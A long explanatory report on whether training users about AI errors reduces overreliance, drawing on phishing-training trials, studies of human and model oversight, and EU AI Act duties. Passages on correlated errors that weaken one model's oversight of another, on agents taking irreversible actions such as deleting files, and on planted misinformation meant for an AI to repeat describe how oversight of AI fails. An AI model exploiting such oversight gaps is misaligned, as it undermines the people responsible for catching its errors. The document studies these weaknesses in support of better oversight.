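Only the lesson about road photos produced a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone, but it wasn't clearly better than the notes. On the road photos, the lesson group did 1.2 points better than the notes group. With about 50 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 3 points in favour of the notes to about 6 in favour of the lesson. On the exam questions, the lesson group did 4.6 points better, which could also just about be due to chance.

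The notes slowed people down to about 9 seconds per photo, compared with 6 after the lesson, though the lesson itself took time too. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that the notes were not effective in their current form and that a lesson is sufficient without them.

The comparison doesn't fully separate design from teaching, because everyone first read a card about the AI, including its accuracy on several kinds of photo, so even the people who saw only the notes had a little teaching. The AI system's design may also have affected the results of the lesson. The researchers suggest that the lesson added nothing on the exam questions partly because GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that it couldn't determine the answer, so people already knew when to be careful.

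*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) compared a tutorial with explanations. It had 249 people answer logic questions with help from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. One group got the tutorial, one got explanations, one got both and one got neither. The tutorial was four questions with feedback on participants' mistakes. It was meant mainly to correct their view of their own ability, but also showed them that the AI could be wrong. The explanations highlighted the phrases that had most influenced the AI.

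Neither measure had a significant effect on accuracy or appropriate reliance, and combining them didn't help. But the teaching again improved what people knew. After the tutorial, people who had misjudged their own scores estimated them more accurately, with the average error falling from 1.67 to 1.14 questions out of six.

The tutorial appeared to harm people who had at first underestimated themselves. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%. The paper suggests that they became overconfident or lost faith in the AI, but luck may explain much of the fall. Some would have underestimated their scores because they had guessed well on the first six questions, and they couldn't expect the same luck on the next six. The analysis didn't compare these people with similar people who had no tutorial.

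These results give an employer no good reason to replace its lessons with a new interface, or the reverse. Both experiments are from 2023 and used much weaker AI systems than those available now. Neither tested the more promising design changes, such as links to sources, models that decline to answer, or ratings from other models.

The trial with physicians could have been a much better test if it had included two groups of untrained doctors, one with the traffic light and one without. Such a trial would also need to last for months, because the physicians saw the traffic light only during a single session of about 75 minutes. After a year of seeing it, they might pay it as little attention as Skitka's students paid to the word "Verify".

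## How far does the lesson of phishing carry over to AI?

The phishing trials are a good guide to how little a short lesson changes what people do, but they understate how much a small change is worth with AI. A security team gains little when slightly fewer employees click on malicious links, because a single click may be enough to let an attacker in. Most wrong AI answers do separate damage, so catching a few more of them reduces the total.

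Security teams also have several defences that work better than training, and not all of them have an equivalent for AI.

### What works better than phishing training

In the 15-month trial in which lessons seemed to backfire, Lain and colleagues also tested warnings. A third of the employees saw a short notice above each fake email saying it looked suspicious. Another third saw a notice that also gave reasons, such as a sender's name that didn't match the address. The rest saw no warning.

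Each group of employees received about 39,000 fake emails. The group without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the group with the short warning and 1,289 for the group with the detailed one. Warnings therefore cut the click rate from about 10% to between 3% and 4%, and the extra detail made no significant difference.

No lesson in the large randomised trials worked nearly as well as these warnings, but the test favoured the warnings. They appeared on every fake email and never on a genuine one, so employees may have learned that a warning meant a company exercise. A real filter would flag some genuine emails and miss some attacks. Still, the warnings marked which emails to doubt, whereas an identical disclaimer under every chatbot answer can't help users pick out which answers to doubt.

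The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported only about 9% of the fake ones, but about 10% of those reports arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a real attack reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, with the first report very probably arriving within five minutes. The security team could then protect everyone else.

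About two thirds of reports were correct. A second automated filter handled most of them, so the IT department had to judge only roughly 1.5 a day by hand, though about 21,000 people at the company had the reporting button. In the last five months, the researchers used employees' reports to find 252 real phishing campaigns, which included 28,830 emails. People kept reporting throughout the trial.

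Reporting phishing emails works even though most people don't do it, because only one person has to notice the attack and report it. The same could be true of AI when many people receive similar output. If one nurse reports that a hospital's AI misreads images from a certain scanner, the hospital can warn everyone who uses it. Reporting helps less when a chatbot invents a different court case for each lawyer.

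Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks organisations rely too much on staff to spot phishing. Its guidance *Phishing attacks*, last reviewed in 2024, recommends four layers of defence: stopping phishing emails from reaching people, helping people identify and report those that arrive, limiting the damage when someone clicks, and responding quickly.

The guidance describes a financial company with about 4,000 employees that received 1,800 emails carrying malicious software. A filter stopped 1,750 of them. Employees clicked on 14 of the remaining 50, but 13 of those clicks did nothing because the devices had up-to-date software. The company found and cleaned the one infected device within hours.

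A lesson that reduced clicks by an eighth, as at UC San Diego Health, would have cut the 14 clicks to about 12. Without the filter, the original click rate would have produced about 500 clicks. The NCSC presumably chose this example because the layers worked. Its guidance also notes that a company whose filter blocks every suspicious email will lose some genuine ones.

In advice quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC says that teaching people to spot suspicious links is still worthwhile once technical defences are in place, partly because trained people report more attacks.

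### Logins that a fake website can't steal

With some defences, it hardly matters whether an employee recognises a fake login page. A code sent by text message isn't quite enough, because the employee can enter it on the fake page along with the password. *Phishing Guidance*, from the American security agencies CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, describes how attackers then use both to log in to the real site.

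In a year-long study, Google's *New research* (2019) found that text-message codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Among users who logged in only with security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, nobody fell victim to targeted phishing. Google also reported no confirmed account takeovers among its 85,000 employees after introducing the keys in early 2017, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals how it stopped phishing attacks for good*.

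Passkeys bring similar protection to ordinary phones and computers. The device stores a secret that works only with the website it was created for, so a fake site can't obtain it, however convincing the page looks. In its 2026 assessment, *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, the NCSC judged that attackers can phish every traditional combination of a password and a second step, but that large-scale attacks on properly implemented passkeys are unlikely.

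The NCSC now tells consumers to choose passkeys wherever they can. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) urged all organisations to adopt phishing-resistant logins, and some organisations have made them compulsory. *CISO Memo 26-05* (2026), for example, makes them compulsory at CMS, the agency that runs America's Medicare programme. These logins solve only part of the problem, because they don't stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment or paying a fake invoice.

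Passkeys work because a device can check exactly whether it is connected to the right website. Few questions about an AI's answer are that simple to check. Software can look up whether a cited case exists, and a law firm could run that check before a lawyer sees the draft. But deciding whether the case supports the argument takes judgement, and no equivalent of a passkey can do that.

### Can ignoring the advice be rational?

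Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. Following the advice takes time from everybody, while the benefit goes only to the few who would otherwise have become victims. It is worthwhile only if:

cost of following the advice < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. At the minimum wage, a person earns that in less than three minutes, so advice that takes longer than that to follow each year would cost more than it could save.

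The advice looks even worse when the harm is also measured in time. About 0.37% of users fell victim each year. If each victim spent ten hours recovering, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user a year. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

These are averages for consumers, whose banks usually refunded them. An employee who clicks on a phishing link may lose nothing while the employer loses millions, so the employer may still benefit from paying for advice that isn't worth the employee's effort. Herley also recommends improving advice rather than abandoning it, by dropping what is outdated, ranking the rest by importance and aiming it at the people most at risk.

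Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people weigh effort against risk this way. They gave online workers a simulated bank account containing up to $5 of real money and told them that a simulated hacker had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of emptying it. Participants could reduce the risk by using a text-message code at each login, which took time.

Of the 125 people who finished the first round, 48% made the choice that was best for them once their time was counted. In a second round, 58% did. People at the highest risk did best, at 63% and then 75%. Two thirds of people at the lowest risk chose the code in the first round, although it was never worth the time for them.

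So people do respond to risk, but they don't weigh costs and benefits as consistently as Herley's argument suggests, and some are too careful. The participants also had the advantage of knowing their chance of being hacked, which real users don't. On policy, though, Redmiles and colleagues largely agree with Herley. In an illustrative calculation with invented risks, making 1,000 workers use the code lost $126 overall, while using it only where it was worthwhile gained $96.

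Passkeys have since provided another answer to Herley. They save users effort, so nobody has to persuade people to adopt them. The NCSC cites Microsoft figures showing that logging in takes 8 seconds on average with a passkey and 69 seconds with a password and a second step.

Herley's inequality gives a different result for AI because AI errors are much more common. At a rate of 0.37% a year, the average person would fall for phishing about once in 270 years, while someone who uses a chatbot all day may well get a wrong answer every week. Suppose an AI invents one citation in 200 and a lawyer needs three minutes to look one up. Checking every citation would then take about ten hours for each fake one found. That is worthwhile for a law firm, which could lose far more than ten hours' work over a fake citation, but not for someone checking trivia for a pub quiz.

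Teaching people to verify everything overlooks this difference, and they may reasonably ignore the advice. Teaching them which outputs are worth checking would take less effort on their part and might lead them to check more often.

### One click or many small errors

Suppose a phishing email reaches 100 employees, each has a 10% chance of clicking, and one click is enough for a breach. If the clicks are independent, the chance of a breach is:

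1 − (1 − 0.10)^100 = 99.997%

If training lowered the click rate by 1.7 points, the reduction found at UC San Diego Health, the rate would fall to 8.3%. The chance of a breach would then be 99.98%, almost the same as without training.

If 100 people each receive a wrong AI answer instead, and each accepted answer does equal damage, the same cut lowers the average number of accepted errors from 10 to 8.3. That removes 17% of the harm, and the percentage is the same for any number of people.

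| People who receive the lure or wrong answer | Chance of a breach at 10% | Chance of a breach at 8.3% | Fall in breach risk | Fall in harm if errors add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.3% | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 35% | 14% | 17% |
| 20 | 88% | 82% | 6% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.98% | under 0.1% | 17% |

Real clicks aren't independent, since a weak lure may fool nobody and a good one a third of the staff, but the pattern still holds. Even with the warnings in Lain and colleagues' trial, which prevented almost two thirds of clicks, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one of 100 people clicked.

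Training helps more once other defences are in place. At the company in the NCSC's example, only one click in 14 installed anything. If that rate held generally, reducing the click rate from 10% to 8.3% would lower the chance of at least one infection among 100 recipients from about 51% to 45%. Training is therefore a reasonable addition to technical defences, though a poor substitute for them.

In much everyday AI use, the harm adds up with each error people accept. If a hospital's doctors accept 17% fewer wrong AI readings, roughly 17% fewer patients suffer from them. The same applies to students who put false dates in their essays and shop assistants who give customers wrong prices. A lesson with the modest effect seen at San Diego could be worth giving in these settings, if it doesn't also make people reject many right answers.

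Other uses are closer to phishing. A programmer may accept dozens of AI-written functions, and a security hole in one of them can be enough for an attacker. An AI agent with access to a company's files may ask a person to approve hundreds of actions, any one of which could delete the only copy of something important. In Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, catching 17% of about three dozen errors would have left around 30, so the firm would still have had to write to the judge.

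How far the lesson of phishing carries over to AI depends on whether the damage grows with each error or the first error causes most of it. Where one error is enough, an organisation needs a safeguard that catches nearly all errors or limits the harm any one can cause, and teaching users does not provide either.

### An attacker adapts to the lesson

Phishers want to fool people, so they change their methods when people learn to recognise the old ones. Herley describes this happening with web addresses. Trainers first told people to distrust addresses made of numbers. Attackers switched to misspelled names, such as "paypa1" with a digit at the end, and then to long addresses that contained the real company's name in the wrong place. Each change made the lesson longer, until ordinary people practically needed to know how the internet's naming system works.

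Lessons on specific AI errors should stay useful for longer than lessons on phishing tricks, at least until the supplier changes the model. Phishers can switch to new tricks once people recognize the old ones, but an AI's errors don't change in response to what users learn. For example, teaching staff that an AI confuses two kinds of woodpecker won't make it start confusing two kinds of owl.

A weaker form of the same pressure may apply to AI, because developers fix the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that remain will tend to look right. Phishing is a much better model for the cases that involve a real adversary, such as when someone plants false information on a website in the hope that an AI will repeat it.

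Users may also find an AI's answer harder to doubt than an unsolicited phishing email, because they asked for the answer and would like it to be true. However, none of the experiments on phishing or AI directly compared the two.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested this with phishing, in an experiment described in *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021). After a short training session, 30 students sorted 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. They knew the study was about phishing but not how many attacks to expect. They detected attacks least accurately when 1% of the emails were attacks.

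This is a small study, and 1% of 300 emails is only three attacks. But if the effect is real, people probably look more alert than they are in the exercises employers use to measure phishing training, and in most experiments on AI advice, where errors are common. Someone who catches half of the errors in an experiment might catch far fewer from an AI that errs once in 200 answers.

Part of the effect may be that people sensibly adjust how much suspicion they need before they reject an item. When nearly every item is genuine, doubting one is usually a mistake, so people accept items more readily, and training has to counteract this tendency every day.

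However, rarer errors don't make a better AI more dangerous overall. Suppose an AI gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong and its users accept half of those, or 25. If a new version gets only 10 wrong, users can't accept more than 10 wrong answers, even if they stop checking. The prevalence effect makes users less likely to catch each error, but it can't cancel out an improvement that large.

### Finding out, checking and refusing

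Someone who clicks on a simulated phishing email can learn of the mistake within a second, but victims of real attacks often don't. In Lain and colleagues' trial, just 6% of employees who fell for a fake email and saw no lesson page reported it immediately. Others may have realised their mistake and kept quiet; the NCSC warns that people who fear punishment won't report their mistakes. AI users are in a similar position to victims of real attacks, because they may never find out that a report contains a false statement.

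Employers could copy the phishing exercise by planting known errors in AI output and telling staff afterwards which ones they missed. This would give staff the experience of failure that helped operators in the Berlin experiments, and it would let the employer measure overreliance in real work. But planting errors is riskier than sending a fake email with a harmless link, because an error that nobody catches could end up in a patient's notes unless the employer reliably removes it.

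Checking an email properly may take a few seconds or require a phone call to the supposed sender. The NCSC says that examining every email in depth would leave too little time for work. Checking AI output can take anything from a glance at a picture to hours of reading, and if it takes as long as doing the task, the AI saves no time. It also often requires professional knowledge, which a phishing course doesn't need to teach.

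Employees can't choose which emails they receive, but users of AI have the advantage of choosing what to ask it. A translator can use it for languages they read well, and a programmer can use it for code that existing tests cover. Training could teach people to choose tasks whose results are easy to check, a lesson with no real counterpart in phishing training. People would make that choice before they see a plausible wrong answer.

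Wrongly rejecting an AI answer does harm similar in some ways to wrongly rejecting an email. Most emails and most AI answers are useful, so general suspicion leads people to reject a lot of useful material. An employee who ignores a genuine email may miss something that only the sender knows, such as a change to a meeting. An employee who rejects a correct AI answer can usually do the work without it, but may do it worse. As AI gets better than its users at more tasks, rejecting its correct answers will do more harm.

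### Which findings carry over?

The gap between knowledge and behaviour almost certainly carries over to AI, since it also appeared in experiments with pilots and AI users. Studies of AI training almost certainly also need an untrained group and equally hard tests before and after the course. Short optional lessons will probably work no better for AI than for phishing, because people can close the page in either case.

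A small effect from training may be worth having in most uses of AI, even though it is hardly worth having against phishing. The hope that technology will make the user's judgement nearly irrelevant doesn't carry over to most uses of AI either. Passkeys have done this for stolen passwords, but it has happened only where a machine can check the exact thing that matters.

Teaching about AI has two advantages over teaching about phishing. AI errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile in work where mistakes have serious consequences, and AI systems, unlike phishers, don't change their behaviour to defeat the lesson. But checking AI output takes more effort and expertise, which may well matter more than these advantages. Someone who has learned to look at a sender's address can do the same with the next email, but someone who has learned that AI can misdiagnose a rash still needs to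 know enough about rashes to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

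## When does a trained user count as a layer of oversight?

A trained user counts as a layer of oversight only if the user catches some errors that the other checks miss, can stop those errors before they do harm, and has been tested to measure how many of the AI's errors they catch. A certificate from a course on AI errors doesn't show that any of these conditions is met.

Organisations use layers so that one check can make up for another's weaknesses, as the NCSC recommends for phishing. Two checks that each miss half of all errors will together miss a quarter if they fail independently, but still half if they miss the same errors. To calculate the combined rate, an organisation needs to know how often each check works, and it should count only checks that can stop an error.

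### What the person doing the checking needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person can reliably reduce an AI system's risks only if they meet four conditions. The person needs causal power, such as a working stop button. They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and what to do about it. The third condition is self-control, which someone may lose if the job is so dull that their mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to prevent the harm.

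Teaching users about AI errors mainly improves their epistemic access. The other conditions depend largely on the employer, who decides, for example, whether a lawyer may delay a filing to check it and whether accuracy matters more than finishing on time.

Causal power is a particular problem with AI agents, which act on their own instead of only giving answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that some of these errors are irreversible. For example, a user who reads a summary after an agent has deleted the wrong files is too late to prevent the deletion.

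### Users have a task to finish

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who do a task with an AI from people who oversee it. A radiologist who diagnoses patients using AI to look for bleeding in brain scans is doing the task. A senior radiologist who audits those diagnoses, or a safety officer who watches for a decline in the AI's accuracy, is an overseer.

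An appointed overseer's job is to check the AI's output, whereas a user has other work that checking delays. Overseers fail too, partly because people are bad at watching passively for long periods. But a manager can at least give overseers time to check and judge them on how well they do it.

The same person can be both a user and an overseer. In Gaube and colleagues' example, a radiologist who uses an AI also oversees it when they overrule a wrong result and report it. But Gaube and colleagues stress that somebody has to assign the oversight role, train the person and fit the job into the organisation. An employer that buys a chatbot, runs a course and tells staff to be careful has trained its users without appointing any overseers.

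### How much does a user's check add?

Suppose an AI is wrong on 2% of its outputs and users catch 30% of the errors. The share of outputs that are wrong and get through is:

error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) = 2% × 0.70 = 1.4%

A course that raises the catch rate to 35% lowers the share of outputs with uncaught errors to 1.3%. A system with half as many errors lowers it to 0.7%, which users of the original system could match only by catching 65% of errors. Even if users of the better system saw so few errors that they stopped checking, only 1% of its outputs would have uncaught errors, which is still lower than with the course.

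The course may still be worth running, since it is probably cheap and most deployers can't halve the errors of somebody else's model. But they can switch to a better model, add automated checks or stop using AI for tasks it does badly.

An automated check changes how much the user contributes to oversight. Suppose the AI produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and software catches 160 of the wrong ones before the user sees them.

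| Checks in place | Errors the user catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| User only, catching 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Software only | 0 | 40 |
| Software, then a user who catches 30% of what it misses | 12 | 28 |
| Software, then a user who catches 10% of what it misses | 4 | 36 |
| Software, then a user who catches none of what it misses | 0 | 40 |
| Software, then a user who catches 60% of what it misses | 24 | 16 |

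The number of errors users catch among those that got past every other check is more useful to a deployer than their overall catch rate. Suppose there are 200 errors. A user who catches 60 of them, or 30%, could add nothing if all 60 are obvious ones that the software would have caught anyway. Another user might catch only 24, or 12%, and be far more valuable because the software missed all of those.

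### Do people miss the same errors as the software?

Errors that survive an automated check tend to look right, so users may miss them too. Ordinary software showed a similar pattern in a 1980s experiment by Knight and Leveson. Programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and in a million tests the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

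Many companies now use one AI model to check another, but different models can make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 models in pairs and found that both models accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time.

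People seem to be more independent of an AI model than a second model is. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people with four AI models at spotting fake images presented as legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84, while the correlation between people and any single model was only 0.26 to 0.34. This is good evidence that a person can add something that a second model can't, at least for images.

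But people may lose this independence once they see the AI's answer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) warns that independence weakens when doctors defer to a model or when a model conforms to the doctor. The paper cites a trial in which a model listed every diagnosis the doctor listed in 48% of sampled cases when it answered after the doctor, compared with 3% when it answered first. It recommends that doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's.

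The most useful evidence on what users catch after the software has finished comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automated checks. For example, code that was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill ignored them. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

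Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), so users can catch errors that automated checks miss. But the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average is a poor guide to any particular kind of error. The rate also rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

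Most of the 43 misses didn't come from laziness, since participants relied on the automated check alone in only six of them. In 23, they checked further, but too generally, for example by asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, much like the students in Berlin who misremembered a reading they had looked at. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

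Feedback may have helped a great deal. After participants saw how their first-round solutions had done, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks exposed the defect. If feedback could produce that improvement in ordinary work, it would cut the errors that get through by about a third. But every participant got feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain. The second round also came right after the first, so these results don't show whether the gain lasts.

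### Why count users at all?

Users often know things that neither the AI nor the software checking it can access. A nurse can see that the patient in the bed doesn't match the notes, and a lawyer may remember that the client has already rejected an argument. A second model given the same notes as the first can't detect what is missing from them.

Users may also be the only check available, and refusing to count them as a safeguard wouldn't provide a better one. People ask chatbots questions that nobody anticipated, and developers can't list or test every sequence of actions an agent might take. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

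As with phishing, users who catch few errors can still protect others by reporting them. Suppose 20 people meet the same recurring error, each has a 10% chance of noticing it, and half of those who notice it report it to someone who can fix it. If they act independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one person reports it. Reporting doesn't help the people who have already accepted the error, and it fails if the error looks right to everyone.

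### A check that exists only on paper

A deployer can't look up a typical catch rate for its users to include in the calculation. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most oversight research is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

Asking users how well they check won't give us the number either. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. Records of checking would have been just as misleading, since participants did something beyond the compulsory check in 65 of 71 cases.

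Work pressure will probably make the real rate lower than experiments find. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. Professionals may also give an AI more benefit of the doubt than a colleague. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

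A check whose effectiveness no one has measured can do harm if it persuades people to accept a worse system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues that the policies rely on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the policies therefore give agencies a "false sense of security" about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm.

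Suppose a hospital normally requires an AI to be wrong at most 2% of the time. It assumes that its doctors will catch 30% of errors, so it accepts a cheaper system that is wrong 2.8% of the time, expecting errors to get through in just under 2% of cases. If the doctors catch only 10%, errors get through in about 2.5% of cases. Patients would have been safer if the hospital had assumed that its doctors would catch nothing and bought the better system.

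Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. In some studies, operators caught automated systems' errors, and better designs can make better use of people's strengths. In one such design, the AI produces a set of possible answers that has a known chance of including the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has made final decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

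Green disagrees with Sterz and colleagues less than it seems. Before institutions rely on human oversight, Green wants them to produce evidence that people can do it. That position allows for people catching some errors, and Sterz and colleagues don't claim that people usually catch them. A deployer that accepts Sterz and colleagues' more hopeful reading still needs evidence that its own staff can provide that oversight.

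### What a deployer would have to measure

Airports have long collected this kind of evidence. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the machine immediately shows whether it was a planted image. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

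Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. But the planted images were easier, and screeners found a higher share of them than of the smuggled items, where they found about 79%. Planted errors therefore seem useful for comparing people or tracking changes, but they can make a check look more effective than it is.

The airport's data also lacked a usable count of false alarms, which an AI deployer would need. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, and users catch 30% of its errors but also reject 5% of its right answers. They would reject about eight right answers for every error they catch.

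Measuring a person's catch rate takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 planted images per screener to compare screeners roughly, and over 200 if the score has consequences for the person. A deployer can pool its users' results, but checking whether a course raised their catch rate from 30% to 35% would still take roughly 1,400 planted errors before the course and 1,400 after it.

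Testing whether doctors and an AI tend to make the same errors takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals compare both on the same cases before adopting a model. In their invented example, doctors are wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases. In the imaginary audit, both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a model if the overlap is more than 1.2 times what independence would produce. At these error rates, a doctor-model pair with independent errors would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit.

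The planted errors should resemble those that get past the automated checks, and the deployer should report the results separately for each kind of error. It should count an error as caught only if the user stopped or fixed it. The deployer could reveal each planted error as soon as a user accepts the output, to keep it out of real work. It has to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

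Even organisations with a duty to measure performance can fail to do so consistently. In *Aviation Security*, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2016) found that nearly 14% of American airports had reported no results from planted images in the 2013 fiscal year, partly because some new X-ray machines couldn't run the tests. The agency in charge required retraining for screeners who scored below a target, but it kept the target secret and didn't analyse the results nationally.

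Few small firms could plant thousands of errors every time a supplier updates a model. They can still teach staff to check the AI's output, and they can fix the problems staff report. But when deciding whether an AI is accurate enough to use, they should assume that staff will catch none of its errors.

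## Who bears responsibility under the law when a user trusts a wrong AI output?

Legal responsibility depends largely on the user's role and how much control they had. A Canadian tribunal made an airline compensate a customer who had believed its chatbot. American judges have punished lawyers for citing nonexistent cases that an AI generated. In a case over a fatal crash, a jury divided the fault between Tesla and a driver who had relied on the company's software. Among other duties, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them to support training for their staff, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to show that the training makes people accept fewer wrong answers.

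### Three duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, calls the company that puts an AI system on the market its provider. Its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. Three of its articles bear on overreliance:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
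|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

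The European Commission's *Article 14*, a copy of the current legal text, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities. Separate confirmation may matter, since a second person in the cockpit made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, but both people could defer to the same wrong match.

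The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They can still organise their own staff as they choose, and the article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

An ordinary chatbot generally isn't a high-risk system, so a European law firm that used one to draft motions would usually have only the Article 4 duty.

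### What the EU changed in 2026

Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure, to their best extent, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that the Commission proposed replacing this mandatory duty in November 2025. However, in March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for amendments that would still require providers to help improve their staff's AI literacy, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

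The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is a compromise that took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

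According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty wouldn't suit every organisation and would burden smaller companies in particular. The regulation also requires governments and the Commission to support organisations' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

The Digital Omnibus left the training duty in Article 26 unchanged but postponed it, along with Article 14. Both articles will apply to high-risk uses such as hiring from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. As a result, only the weakest of the three duties is in force in December 2026.

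Some systems may be exempt from the stricter duties for much longer. If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Companies often replace their models, so whether the rules cover an older system may depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

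National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A written before the amendment, says that penalties depend on national law and are more likely if poor training led to an incident. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, so an injured person has to rely on other laws.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. Companies can also be liable under product liability law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive also lets courts reduce a company's liability if the injured person was partly at fault.

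### Who has to prevent automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The causes of automation bias include tiredness, workload, poor training and a lack of accountability, and the deployer controls most of these. The provider mainly controls the interface and the instructions.

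Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will interpret the duty as one they can meet by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. That would be a poor safeguard. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment in Berlin, all the students had heard that the aid could fail, and most accepted its wrong diagnosis.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign trained and competent overseers. Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier think it could be better read as also requiring deployers to make overseers aware of automation bias, as far as deployers control its causes, because anyone deciding what training is necessary should take Article 14 into account. Their interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

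A duty about awareness would be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind and a court usually has only one bad decision to examine. Even an overseer who catches 90% of errors will miss some, so a single miss is weak evidence that they were biased. Experts could look for patterns in the system's logs, such as approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the output. But the experts would miss the problem Reichenbach and colleagues found in Berlin, where some people opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

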